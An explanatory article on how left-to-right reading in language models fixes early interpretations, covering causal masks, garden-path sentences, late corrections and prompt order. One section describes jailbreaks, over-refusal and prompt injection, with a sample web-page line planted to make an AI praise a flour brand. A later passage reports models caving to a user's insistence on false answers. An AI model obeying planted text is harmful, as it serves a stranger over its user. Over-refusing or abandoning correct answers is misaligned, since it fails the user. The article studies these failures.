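# Premature commitment in language models: how left-to-right reading fixes early interpretations, and what that does to safety

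## How a language model reads a prompt from left to right

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives a prompt, which is all the text that comes before its reply, and produces the reply one piece at a time. Most chat models process the prompt from left to right, so what they compute for a word can depend on the words before it but not on the words after it. But people correct themselves, put the "not" late, or explain the purpose of a request only after making it. A delayed qualifier is a later word or sentence that changes what earlier text means.

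Premature commitment is a failure in which a model settles on an interpretation, decision or answer before taking into account the text that should determine it. It becomes a safety problem when the model then follows an instruction the user withdrew, obeys a command a stranger planted in a document, refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. The examples here treat every word as one token. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the token and its position. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers (36 in one small model discussed below), and each layer computes a new list, called a hidden state, for every token. To choose the next token, the model converts the last token's hidden state from the final layer into a probability for every token in its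 vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Nearly all current language models use the transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state, each a list of numbers. It compares one token's query with another token's key, and the better they match, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's state. The second step, called feed-forward, transforms each token's state separately. One token can therefore influence another's state only through attention, so limits on attention determine which tokens each state can depend on.

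The causal mask is the rule that each token may draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes attention with the mask as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

$$M_{ij}=0 \text{ if } j\le i, \qquad M_{ij}=-\infty \text{ if } j>i$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of one key. Token $i$ receives information and token $j$ supplies it. Softmax exponentiates each row of scores and divides the results by their sum, so the weights in a row add up to one. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, a later token gets a weight of exactly zero and adds nothing to that sum, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes explicit by running the sum only up to the current position. Later tokens therefore have no influence on token $i$.

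For the prompt "The bank was muddy" the mask looks like this:

| State of | draws on "The" | draws on "bank" | draws on "was" | draws on "muddy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | yes | no | no | no |
| bank | yes | yes | no | no |
| was | yes | yes | yes | no |
| muddy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The mask is needed for training, when a model predicts every token of a text at once, each from the tokens before it. Without the mask, the model could copy the token it should predict. When the model writes an answer, the later tokens do not exist yet, so the mask has nothing to hide. But a prompt is available in full from the start, so the mask hides tokens that the model could otherwise use. In *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) call the mask an unnecessary constraint during prefill, the phase in which the model processes the prompt before producing any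 output.

### Why the state of an early word never changes

Take two prompts, "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", and follow the word "bank" upwards through the layers.

1. Before the first layer, its list of numbers depends on the word and its position, which are the same in both prompts.
2. In the first layer, attention mixes in values from "The" and "bank" only. Both are the same in both prompts, and the feed-forward step brings in nothing from elsewhere. The result is again identical.
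3. The second layer starts from identical states for the first two words, so it too produces identical states for them. The same holds for every layer above.

Whatever the model computed for "bank", whether a riverside, a place with cashiers or some mixture, is still there unchanged when "muddy" arrives.

Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, checked this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. Zhang stored the keys and values of a document, reloaded them and let the model continue, then compared the result with a run that processed everything from scratch. All 24 generated tokens matched. The scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to rounding in the hardware. The test is tiny, but the three steps above already prove the point, and the experiment mainly confirms that real software works this way.

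Because old keys and values never change, a model can store them in a KV cache instead of computing them again for each new token. Two prompts that begin with exactly the same tokens can also share the cache for those tokens. A passage from the middle of another prompt cannot be reused this way, because its states depend on what came before it. In Zhang's measurements on documents of 255 to 3,774 tokens, reusing stored states cut computation by a factor of 9 to 50, with the largest saving on the longest document. *Mirage* (2026) describes the practice as widespread in open-source systems and commercial services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges between 2.5% and 10% of its normal input price for text read from the cache, according to its *Prompt caching* documentation. Only text before the first change can be reused, so a customer who edits the opening instructions loses nearly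 all of the benefit, while one who edits the last message keeps it for everything earlier.

This gives providers a reason to keep the mask even when the whole prompt is available at once. If every token could draw on every other, each new message in a conversation would change the states of all the earlier messages, and the provider would have to recompute them. Katz and colleagues designed their alternative to limit this recomputation. They lift the mask inside each block of the prompt, such as the developer's opening instructions or the user's message, but not between blocks, so a provider can still store the opening instructions once and reuse them.

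### What the last position can still do

The word "no" does not appear in the bottom row of the table because the last position can draw on the entire prompt. The model chooses its next token from the state of that position.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. Exceptions require parameter values that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. So a late "not" almost surely changes the state that produces the answer, but that change may have no effect on the answer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this. The last token has to fit the most information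 into a fixed-length list of numbers, and it alone generates the next token.

A garden-path sentence opens in a way that invites a reading that a later word rules out. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) gives the example "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, until "ran" shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. In a model with a causal mask, "ran" cannot change the states of "the deer", but the states from "ran" onwards can encode the corrected reading. What the model does next depends on which of these states it draws on, and Ding writes that this "cannot be decided from the architecture alone". An early state may also encode more than the wrong reading. Ding cites Hanna and Mueller, who found features for both readings of such openings in small models.

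The mask makes misreading possible but not inevitable. A wrong answer to a prompt with a late correction is weak evidence that the mask caused the error, because the error could also come from flawed patterns learned in training, a misleading message format, or text unlike anything the model has processed before. Two kinds of experiment test the cause more directly. In activation patching, researchers replace some of a model's hidden states with those from another input. If replacing the states of the early words changes the answer, the answer depends on those states. Researchers can also change the mask or the order of the text and see whether the error goes away.

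### Models with other masks

The causal mask is one of several possible designs. The paper that introduced Google's T5 model, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), sorts them by which tokens may attend to which.

| Kind of model | A prompt token draws on | An answer token draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only (most chat models) | itself and earlier prompt tokens | the whole prompt, itself and earlier answer tokens |
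| Encoder-only (BERT) | the whole prompt | nothing: the model outputs a label or score instead of writing an answer |
| Encoder-decoder (T5) | the whole prompt | the whole prompt, itself and earlier answer tokens |
| Prefix model | the whole prompt | the whole prompt, itself and earlier answer tokens |

Encoder-decoder and prefix models look the same in the table but differ in construction. An encoder-decoder has one stack of layers for the prompt and another for the answer, while a prefix model uses a single stack for both. Every design below the first row has bidirectional attention over the prompt, so a prompt token can also draw on the prompt tokens after it. In these designs, the state for "bank" depends on whether "muddy" or "closed" comes after it. The T5 paper calls the lack of bidirectional attention in decoder-only models a "fundamental and frequently cited drawback", since the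 answer has to rely on a needlessly limited representation of the prompt. But none of these designs lets an answer token draw on later answer tokens. Bidirectional attention over the prompt can help a model understand a late correction, but it doesn't let the model change a word it has already written.

Developers can change the mask of a finished model, but the model then needs further training. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) turned Google's decoder-only Gemma into an encoder by enabling bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, which is further training on specific tasks. When Katz and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model with the causal mask and then tested it with their looser mask, it scored 0.1% or less on three question-answering benchmarks. Training fits a model's parameters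 to the mask it uses, so switching the mask off without retraining cannot show how much the mask was limiting the model.

### Three things called commitment

The word "commitment" covers three different events in this field, and the causal mask accounts for only one.

No decoder-only model can revise its early states, as in the "bank" example above. This is true on every prompt and is mostly harmless.

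A language model can settle on an answer before writing it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how early this happens. They gave Qwen3-4B simple tasks, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required several lines of text before a final yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they computed the probability the model gave each answer. They dated the decision to the first point at which the eventual answer had a probability of about 88% or more and stayed ahead afterward. On average, that point came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable.

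The measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. In a harder task, with an accuracy of 84%, the model also settled early on wrong answers. Steering the internal preference did not reliably change the written answer, so the researchers do not claim that the preference causally controls it. An early decision need not be premature, since the model may have finished the arithmetic by then. The model also had the whole prompt available before it wrote its first token, so it cannot have decided early because a later part of the prompt was hidden.

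A system can commit itself by sending output or starting an action. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that lets a robot choose which object to grasp while a person is still speaking. The choice becomes final once the estimated probability of one object passes a threshold. The model that estimates this probability has bidirectional attention and re-reads all the words so far after each new one, so its early states change. The commitment comes entirely from the rule about when to act. Speech can commit a system in the same way. *SayWhen* (2026), which covers voice agents that start talking before the user has finished, separates public commitments from private steps such as looking something up. An ordinary chat model also commits in this sense with every token, because each token becomes input for the next. The model can add a correction but cannot delete earlier tokens. Diffusion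 language models, which fill in masked positions in any order, do not have this restriction in the same form.

One of these events can lead to another. A misread early word may affect a decision, which may then become a command to a robot. But fixing one problem may not fix the others. A robot could still move too soon if the causal mask were removed, and waiting for the end of the sentence would not change the hidden states of "bank".

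### Refusals, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Refusal training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training shifts the model towards the replies they prefer. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that those judgments vary and contain errors. The resulting model errs in both directions. It may over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. It may also answer a request that it should refuse, and an input designed to make a safety-trained model do this is called a jailbreak.

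Prompt injection is a different attack, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. The attacker need not be the user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a recipe, and the web page contains a line telling AI systems to praise a certain brand of flour. If the summary praises the flour, the injection has worked. The causal mask does not prevent this, because it encodes only the order of the tokens, not who wrote them. A model depends on its training and on the markers between messages to distinguish the user's request from the line on the web page.

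Researchers measure both attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, as judged by a stated test. The rate means little without the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that success rates for prompt injection had been falling over time, while Help Net Security gives a rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. These findings can both be true, since a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would correspond to only about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

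## Garden-path sentences and corrected statements

Garden-path sentences are a good test of premature commitment because the experimenter knows which reading the opening suggests and which word rules it out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the ambiguity comes from "hunted", which can take an object or stand alone. "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the object, has the same words up to and including "the deer", so a decoder-only model computes the same states for "the deer" in both sentences. A comma after "hunted" would have removed the ambiguity before the model reached "the deer".

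### Did the man hunt the deer?

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and a large set of models questions that test whether they misread garden-path sentences. The human participants, who saw each sentence one word at a time, answered these questions correctly 37.0% of the time. On easy questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, they were correct 95.4% of the time.

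The researchers count "no" as the correct answer, though they acknowledge that the accurate one is "not necessarily". A man who is hunting when a deer runs into the woods may well be hunting that deer, so a reader who understood the sentence perfectly could still say yes.

To separate misreading from sensible guessing, the researchers swapped the clauses: "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted." This removes the garden path but leaves the guess just as tempting. They also tried unlikely objects ("While the man hunted the child ran into the woods") and verbs like "washed". In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy washed himself, so "no" really is the answer to whether he washed the dog. The accuracy of two OpenAI models shows how much this matters:

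| Type of sentence | GPT-4, garden path | GPT-4, clauses swapped | o1-preview, garden path | o1-preview, clauses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely object (hunted, deer) | 9% | 16% | 68% | 44% |
| Unlikely object (hunted, child) | 62% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Verb like "washed" (washed, dog) | 22% | 83% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-4 does badly on the deer sentences in either order, so most of its errors there don't come from reading left to right. The "washed" sentences are much better evidence of a left-to-right effect. Swapping their clauses raises GPT-4's accuracy by 60 points, which suggests that the opening often led to a wrong final answer. Even this gap may not come from the causal mask alone, since careful writers put a comma after "washed" and the training data probably contains few such sentences without one. o1-preview, which reasons in text before it answers, has almost no gap.

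*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) extended the comparison to 31 models and seven kinds of difficult sentence. On the deer type, GPT-5 with little reasoning scored 32% on garden paths and 27% with the clauses swapped, so again word order explains none of its errors. Garden paths did lower accuracy on other types. For sentences like "The chef hired last month worked overtime", GPT-5 correctly answered whether the chef hired someone 65% of the time, compared with 98% when the sentence included "which was hired".

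Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its accuracy by 55 points on the deer type and 29 on the chef type. Longer reasoning does not change the hidden states of the prompt. It only adds new tokens, whose states can encode a better reading, so the prompt's states cannot have forced the wrong answer. But turning reasoning on lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on the deer type by 27 points.

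### Both readings at once

The word "commitment" suggests that the model picks one reading at "the deer" and drops the other. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested this on openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" could be the object of "signed" or the subject of the next clause. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a hidden state into features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as nouns that are objects.

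In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, more than half of the features relevant to each reading were active on the same ambiguous openings. When the researchers turned up the subject features, switched off the object features and adjusted those that mark the end of a clause, the model's usual preference reversed. Doing the same to randomly chosen features changed nothing. A separate tool that estimates grammatical relations from hidden states also gave both readings some probability in every layer except the last, where the tool worked poorly.

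The early states therefore favour one reading but still represent the other, so later tokens can draw on it. But when Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, follow-up questions about complete sentences, the features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those that had processed the ambiguity (0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for another). Many of the influential features simply favoured "yes" or "no". The work covers only these two small models, and the features the researchers examined account for only part of each model's behaviour.

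If models keep track of several readings at once, a garden-path sentence should surprise them less than it surprises people, and it does. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) starts from earlier measurements on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset". People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words in these sentences than after "The girl who was fed the lamb". The extra surprise in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

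Timkey and colleagues tested whether the number of readings kept open explains the gap between predicted and human delays. They used models that keep an explicit list of possible sentence structures and varied its length from 1 to 1,000. Shorter lists predicted longer delays, but the predictions stayed far below the human delays, even after the researchers removed every correct structure from the list. A model's mild surprise is therefore poor evidence that it keeps more readings open than a person does.

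People may be doing something else at that word. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) fit human reading times better by measuring how far each new word shifts the probabilities of the possible sentence structures. Their program reanalyses the words seen so far after each new word, whereas a decoder-only model cannot revise its early states.

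### The residue

Even after readers abandon a misreading, it can also affect how they complete an unrelated sentence. In a 2006 experiment that Ding describes, van Gompel and colleagues gave people a garden-path sentence to read, followed by a fragment to finish, such as "While the nurse washed". Participants supplied an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when the earlier sentence had a comma to prevent the misreading.

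Ding ran a version of this experiment on 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, and 22 of them took part in the main measurement. Each trial put a sentence like the one about the deer in front of a new fragment that shared no content words with it. Ding then compared the probabilities of two ways to continue:

$$L=\log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

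The two strings differ only in the position of the comma. A high $L$ means that the model leans towards reading "the baby" as the object of "washed".

Simply comparing $L$ after the deer sentence with $L$ after its comma version would be misleading. The deer sentence lacks a comma that most writers would include, and a model might pick up the habit of leaving commas out, which would raise $L$ without any misreading. Changing the verb instead would mix the effect of the misreading with the effect of the verb. Ding therefore used four sentences:

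| First sentence | Comma | Verb can take an object | Garden path |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | no | yes | yes |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | no | no | no |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | yes | yes | no |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | yes | no | no |

The residue is the difference between two differences:

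$$A=\left(L_{\text{hunted}}-L_{\text{slept}}\right)-\left(L_{\text{hunted + comma}}-L_{\text{slept + comma}}\right)$$

The two sentences in each bracket have the same punctuation, so the general effect of a missing comma cancels out. The second bracket gives the effect of using "hunted" instead of "slept" when nobody could misread the sentence. Subtracting it from the first leaves the effect that depends on both conditions for the garden path, a missing comma and a verb that can take an object. With invented values of 1.0 and 0.1 in the first bracket and 0.4 and 0.2 in the second, the result would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

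Averaged over the models, the real figure was 0.72 nats. Nats are natural-logarithm units, so a difference of $x$ nats multiplies the odds by $e^x$. Since $e^{0.72}$ is about 2.05, the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds of treating the baby as an object. An increase of that size would raise a probability of 50% to 67%.

For comparison, Ding measured the effect of a sentence in which the deer stays the object ("While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods"). That effect works out at about 0.95 nats, which makes the odds 2.6 times as high. The residue was 76% of the effect in nats, so by this measure, learning that the deer was not the object undid only about a quarter of it.

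The residue was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in all but one, Pythia-160M. Its size varied a lot with the sentences used. The median was 0.36 nats (odds 1.4 times as high) on a set that Ding held back until the analysis was fixed, and 1.05 nats (2.9 times) on sentences from an older psychology experiment. The residue also appeared when the models wrote freely. Across 12 models, the share of completions with an object rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points, after the same subtraction of controls.

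Ding also checked two rival explanations. One is that the subtraction doesn't remove all of the comma habit. Replacing "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object, keeps the verb and the missing comma but blocks most of the misreading. The garden path's effect was still 0.47 nats larger than this control's, so about two thirds of the effect left after the subtraction depends on having a noun that could be an object.

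The other is that the string "hunted the deer" has an effect regardless of the grammar. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer cannot be the object, and the median effect fell to 12% of the residue. But it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model. So in some of the stronger models, a fair part of the residue may come from three words that often occur together rather than from an analysis of the whole sentence.

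### Where the residue comes from

The residue could come from the states of "the deer", which the model computed before the correction, or from the states of "ran into the woods", which it computed afterwards. Ding tested this with activation patching in nine models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with those from the comma version, where the deer is the subject from the start, and let the model recompute the rest of the sentence. The model then processed the new fragment using the replacement states for "the deer" and the original states for everything else.

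With replacement states for "the deer", only 37% of the residue remained on average, and only 1% remained in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. With replacement states for "ran into the woods", an average of 101% remained. Overwriting states might itself do damage, so Ding also swapped in states of "the deer" from a copy of the garden-path sentence with "It was a quiet morning" in front of it. Those states encode the same wrong reading, and between 70% and 111% of the residue survived.

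This is direct evidence that states the causal mask prevents a model from revising can influence what it writes later. Ding did not run the experiment on a model with bidirectional attention, so the result does not prove that a different mask would remove the influence. The smaller models kept more of the residue after the swap, up to 0.71 in Qwen3-8B, so in at least some models the residue has sources other than "the deer".

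The later words have the opposite effect, which Ding calls adaptation. After one garden-path sentence, a model becomes readier for another with the same structure. To isolate this effect, Ding kept the opening of the sentence fixed and varied only the rest. The more surprising the word that ruled out the first reading, the less the model expected an object the next time. This held in the three models where Ding had predicted it and not in the other two. Some models also began writing garden-path sentences, which made up as much as 29% of completions after a garden-path sentence, compared with at most 2.4% after a sentence with a comma.

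So the correction does affect the model, and the two influences coexist. This helps explain why patching over the states of "ran into the woods" nearly doubled the residue in the two largest models, since those states had apparently been reducing it.

A large residue does not predict wrong answers either. Ding asked the models questions such as whether the man had hunted the deer, and compared their answers with the residue for each sentence. In the ten models that could answer easy control questions, the correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15, so the wrong answers and the residue seem to have different causes.

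### A meeting moved from Thursday to Monday

Garden-path sentences are rare in real prompts, but corrections are common. Ding's second experiment uses 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then has to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". The texts are built from ten patterns, which also cover details such as a person's city, a start time or a favourite colour.

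For each text, Ding computed the log-odds of the old value against the new one. Some preference for "Thursday" could arise just because the word appears in the prompt, so the first sentence of the control text is about something else: "The dinner is on Thursday." The pull of the old value is the difference in log-odds between the test text and the control text.

In eight of nine models, the old value had a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats, so the odds of "Thursday" were 1.8 to 10 times as high as they would have been if Thursday had belonged to the dinner. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value by about as much as the most affected model moved towards it. Ding does not explain why. Chat training alone cannot account for it, because the only other chat-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a pull of 1.8 nats.

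The mechanism differs from that of the garden-path residue, though the result looks similar. Ding repeated the patching, this time replacing the states of "The meeting is on Thursday" with states of the same words after the label "Mistake:". If the pull arose because the model processed the statement before the correction, the swap should have weakened it considerably. But at least 72% of the pull remained in all eight models, contrary to Ding's prediction. The label may have barely changed those states. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that the causal mask causes the pull, since a warning in advance reduced it so little.

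Ding traced the route with attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from drawing on others. Preventing the answer from drawing on the correction raised the pull in all nine models, as it should. The other results split the models into two groups:

- In six models, blocking the answer's access to the old statement made little difference, but blocking access for all the tokens after that statement removed the pull. The old value reached the answer through later words, including those of the correction itself.
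- In the other three (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B), the pull fell by at least half when Ding blocked only the answer's access to the old statement. These models drew on the old statement directly, much as they drew on "the deer".

### From a pull to a wrong answer

Ding measures pull relative to the control, so a model can show a strong pull and still get the day right. Suppose that in the dinner version the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" are 1 to 100. The strongest pull Ding found would raise them to about 1 to 10, and "Monday" would still be far more likely. Ding's conclusion that eight of nine models "still prefer a value after it has been corrected" therefore goes further than the measurement. Ding tested no closed chat models, because the method needs exact probabilities and access to hidden states.

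Separate evidence on wrong answers comes from *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026), which tested 39 models, including closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The models read long lists in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", kept receiving new values, and then had to report the latest value for each category. Average accuracy fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Of the errors, 56% were earlier values of the right category, and almost none were invented.

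A model can therefore give an old value instead of the new one in its final answer, but the averages suggest that this takes many updates. Keeping track of a single moved meeting is far easier than keeping track of these lists, which have 138 entries with three values per category and 13,800 with 300.

The models also differed widely. On a score that combines accuracy at all list lengths, with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 170 and OpenAI's o1 only 22. If both use a causal mask, as most chat models do, the mask can't explain the gap. Training probably matters more. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better still.

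### Deleting the old text instead of correcting it

Ding concludes that "appending a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the corrected text". A correction adds new states to the context but leaves the old ones available, so the outcome depends on how much weight the model gives to each. If an application instead deletes the old statement and processes the prompt again, later tokens have no states from that statement to draw on.

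Deletion has to be thorough to work. In six of Ding's nine models, the old value reached the answer through later words, so if an application removed the sentence but reused the cached states of the text after it, the old value could still influence the answer. The application has to recompute everything after the deletion, which means losing the benefit of caching that text. The old value may also survive in other sentences, such as a reply in which the model repeated it. Deletion also can't undo actions already taken, such as the movement of a robot that acted on the first half of a spoken command.

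Ding infers the advantage of deletion from the location of the residue, without measuring it. Wang and Sun (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Unable to Forget*. Using lists of updated values like those of Chattaraj and Raj, they told models to forget or ignore the earlier entries, which helped only marginally. Such an instruction adds text without removing the entries, so the model can still attend to them.

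The same pattern appears when the error is the model's own. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when its earlier attempt was absent from the prompt, but only 23.3% when its mistaken reasoning was still there. Some of that gap exists without any note, because a model is less likely to change an answer that is already in its prompt, but a drop of 40 points remains after allowing for this. When the note also gave a true reason why the answer was wrong, it corrected 71.4%, even with the old reasoning still in the prompt. If the mistaken reasoning can't be deleted, a correction that includes a reason looks much more effective than one that doesn't.

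Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) report more mixed results in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They took factual questions that a model could answer and had a user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it. Then they asked again, telling the model to disregard any earlier claims. With the whole conversation still in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly. When they replaced the conversation with just the original question and a neutral reply, it answered 42 correctly.

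Partial deletion helped much less. Removing the user's false claims but keeping the opening exchange, in which the model had answered correctly, produced only 23 correct answers out of 46. Wrong text in the prompt is evidently not the only cause of the errors. The instruction to disregard earlier claims may itself cast doubt on a correct answer that is still in the prompt.

The large benefit was also specific to this model. Dutta and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same way, and the gain from clearing the history was too small to be statistically reliable. Across six models accessed through commercial services, 79 of 87 answers were correct with the conversation kept and 75 with a fresh start, though the question was worded slightly differently in the two cases. These models mostly recovered on their own, so clearing the history could help little.

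## Multiple-choice options read before the passage

The early states in the deer and Thursday examples encode something that turns out to be wrong. Early states can also lack information that comes later. Reading tests make the effect of this missing information easy to measure, because an experimenter can put the passage before or after the answer options without changing the wording of either.

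In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) compared two prompt orders on 21 decoder-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt gave the passage, then the question, then four options. The other gave the question, the options and then the passage. Both ended by asking for a letter, and they took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 points, where random guessing would score 25%.

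| Test | Passage first | Passage last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 39.1% | 32.9% | 6.1 |
| SciQ (school science) | 94.2% | 86.9% | 7.3 |
| RACE-M (middle school English exams) | 74.3% | 49.6% | 24.8 |
| RACE-H (high school English exams) | 69.5% | 48.8% | 20.7 |

The RACE passages are several times as long as the others, and Ok and Lee suggest that length widens the gap. But the tests differ in other ways too, and LogiQA and SciQ leave little room for a large gap. On LogiQA, the models do only a little better than guessing in either order. Many SciQ questions can be answered without the passage, and Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, got 92.7% of SciQ questions right that way.

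### One question in both orders

Take an invented passage, "Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre, so she took the bus", and the question "How did Mara travel?" The options are A: by bicycle, B: by bus, C: by train and D: on foot. The causal mask allows the following:

| State of | With the passage first, draws on | With the passage last, draws on |
|---|---|---|
| the passage | the passage so far | the question, the options and the passage so far |
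| the question | the passage and the question so far | the question so far |
| the options | the passage, the question and the options so far | the question and the options so far |
| the final position | everything | everything |

The model's state for "by bus" can encode that the passage supports this option only if the passage comes first. If the passage comes last, the model computes the states of all four options before reading it, so each option's state is the same whether Mara took the bus or walked.

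But the mask hides later text in both orders. When the passage comes first, the model processes "she took the bus" before it has access to the question, which could be about the bus or the tyre. A person might well prefer to read the question first. The mask alone therefore doesn't explain why putting the passage last is worse. There must be another reason why models do well when they process the passage without the question, but badly when they process the options without the passage.

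### Unfamiliar format or forgotten options

One of the two other explanations Ok and Lee considered before settling on the mask is that models have had less practice with the passage-last format. If instruction tuning (further training on requests and good replies) were responsible, tuned models should have a larger gap than their base models. In nine pairs, the gap was 14.70 points for the base models and 14.12 for the tuned ones. Ok and Lee also added five solved passage-last questions to the prompt as examples, which raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

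These tests make instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but they provide little evidence about the earlier training on ordinary text, where reading exercises probably put the passage first. Five examples are also very little practice. A more direct test, which Ok and Lee did not run, would be to fine-tune a decoder-only model on thousands of passage-last questions, keep the causal mask and measure the gap again.

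A similar experiment tested vision-language models, which process an image as a series of tokens alongside the text. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that three such models scored 6 to 26 points higher with the image before the question than after it, depending on the model and test. One of them, InternVL2-8B, scored 61.6% on the MMStar test with the image first and 35.5% with the question first. For each item, the researchers then took five small training steps that pulled the model's question-first answer towards its own image-first answer. Question-first accuracy rose to 61.5% with the mask unchanged. But each step used the model's answer to the same item, so the training may have just copied that answer. The result doesn't prove that practice would teach a model to handle the harder order.

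The other explanation is that the model loses access to the options while it processes the passage. Ok and Lee asked the models to repeat each option word for word, and they did so 94.7% of the time when the passage came last and 93.5% when it came first. The models evidently still have access to the options, though a model that can repeat them may not use them when answering.

Ok and Lee also removed the passage altogether. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the passage last, so the models seemed to gain almost nothing from a late passage. Gemini was an exception, scoring 75.5% with the passage last and 66.4% without it. Ok and Lee also tested ten models on SQuAD, where the model writes its own answer and is scored from 0 to 100 on word overlap with the correct one. The average was 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after the question and 17.3 with no passage, so these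 models did use the late passage, but less effectively than an early one.

The gap also depended on which option was correct. It was 22.4 points when the answer was A and 9.9 when it was D, the option closest to the late passage. The mask hides a late passage from all four options equally, so it can't explain this difference. Models may instead default to a particular letter when unsure. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A to a question about radiators in all four arrangements of the options. If Ok and Lee's models tended to default to D, the gap would be smallest when D was correct.

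### Models that read in both directions

If the mask causes the gap, models without one should not have it. Ok and Lee compared several designs:

| Model | Passage first | Passage last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 decoder-only models | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.72 |
| Flan-T5, four sizes (encoder-decoder) | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.30 |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, six models (encoder-only) | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.02, in favour of passage last |
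| Small Mamba models, five sizes (state-space) | 24.4% | 23.4% | 0.93 |
| FalconMamba-7B base (state-space) | 72.2% | 54.0% | 18.23 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (hybrid), LogiQA only | 66.8% | 46.7% | 20.12 |
| Dream 7B base (diffusion) | 77.6% | 78.0% | 0.43, in favour of passage last |

The encoder-only results are no evidence that the mask causes the gap, because those models averaged 21% to 24% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can't do the task in either order will have no gap, whatever its mask. Ok and Lee set aside the small Mamba models for this reason but still count the encoder-only models in favour of their explanation.

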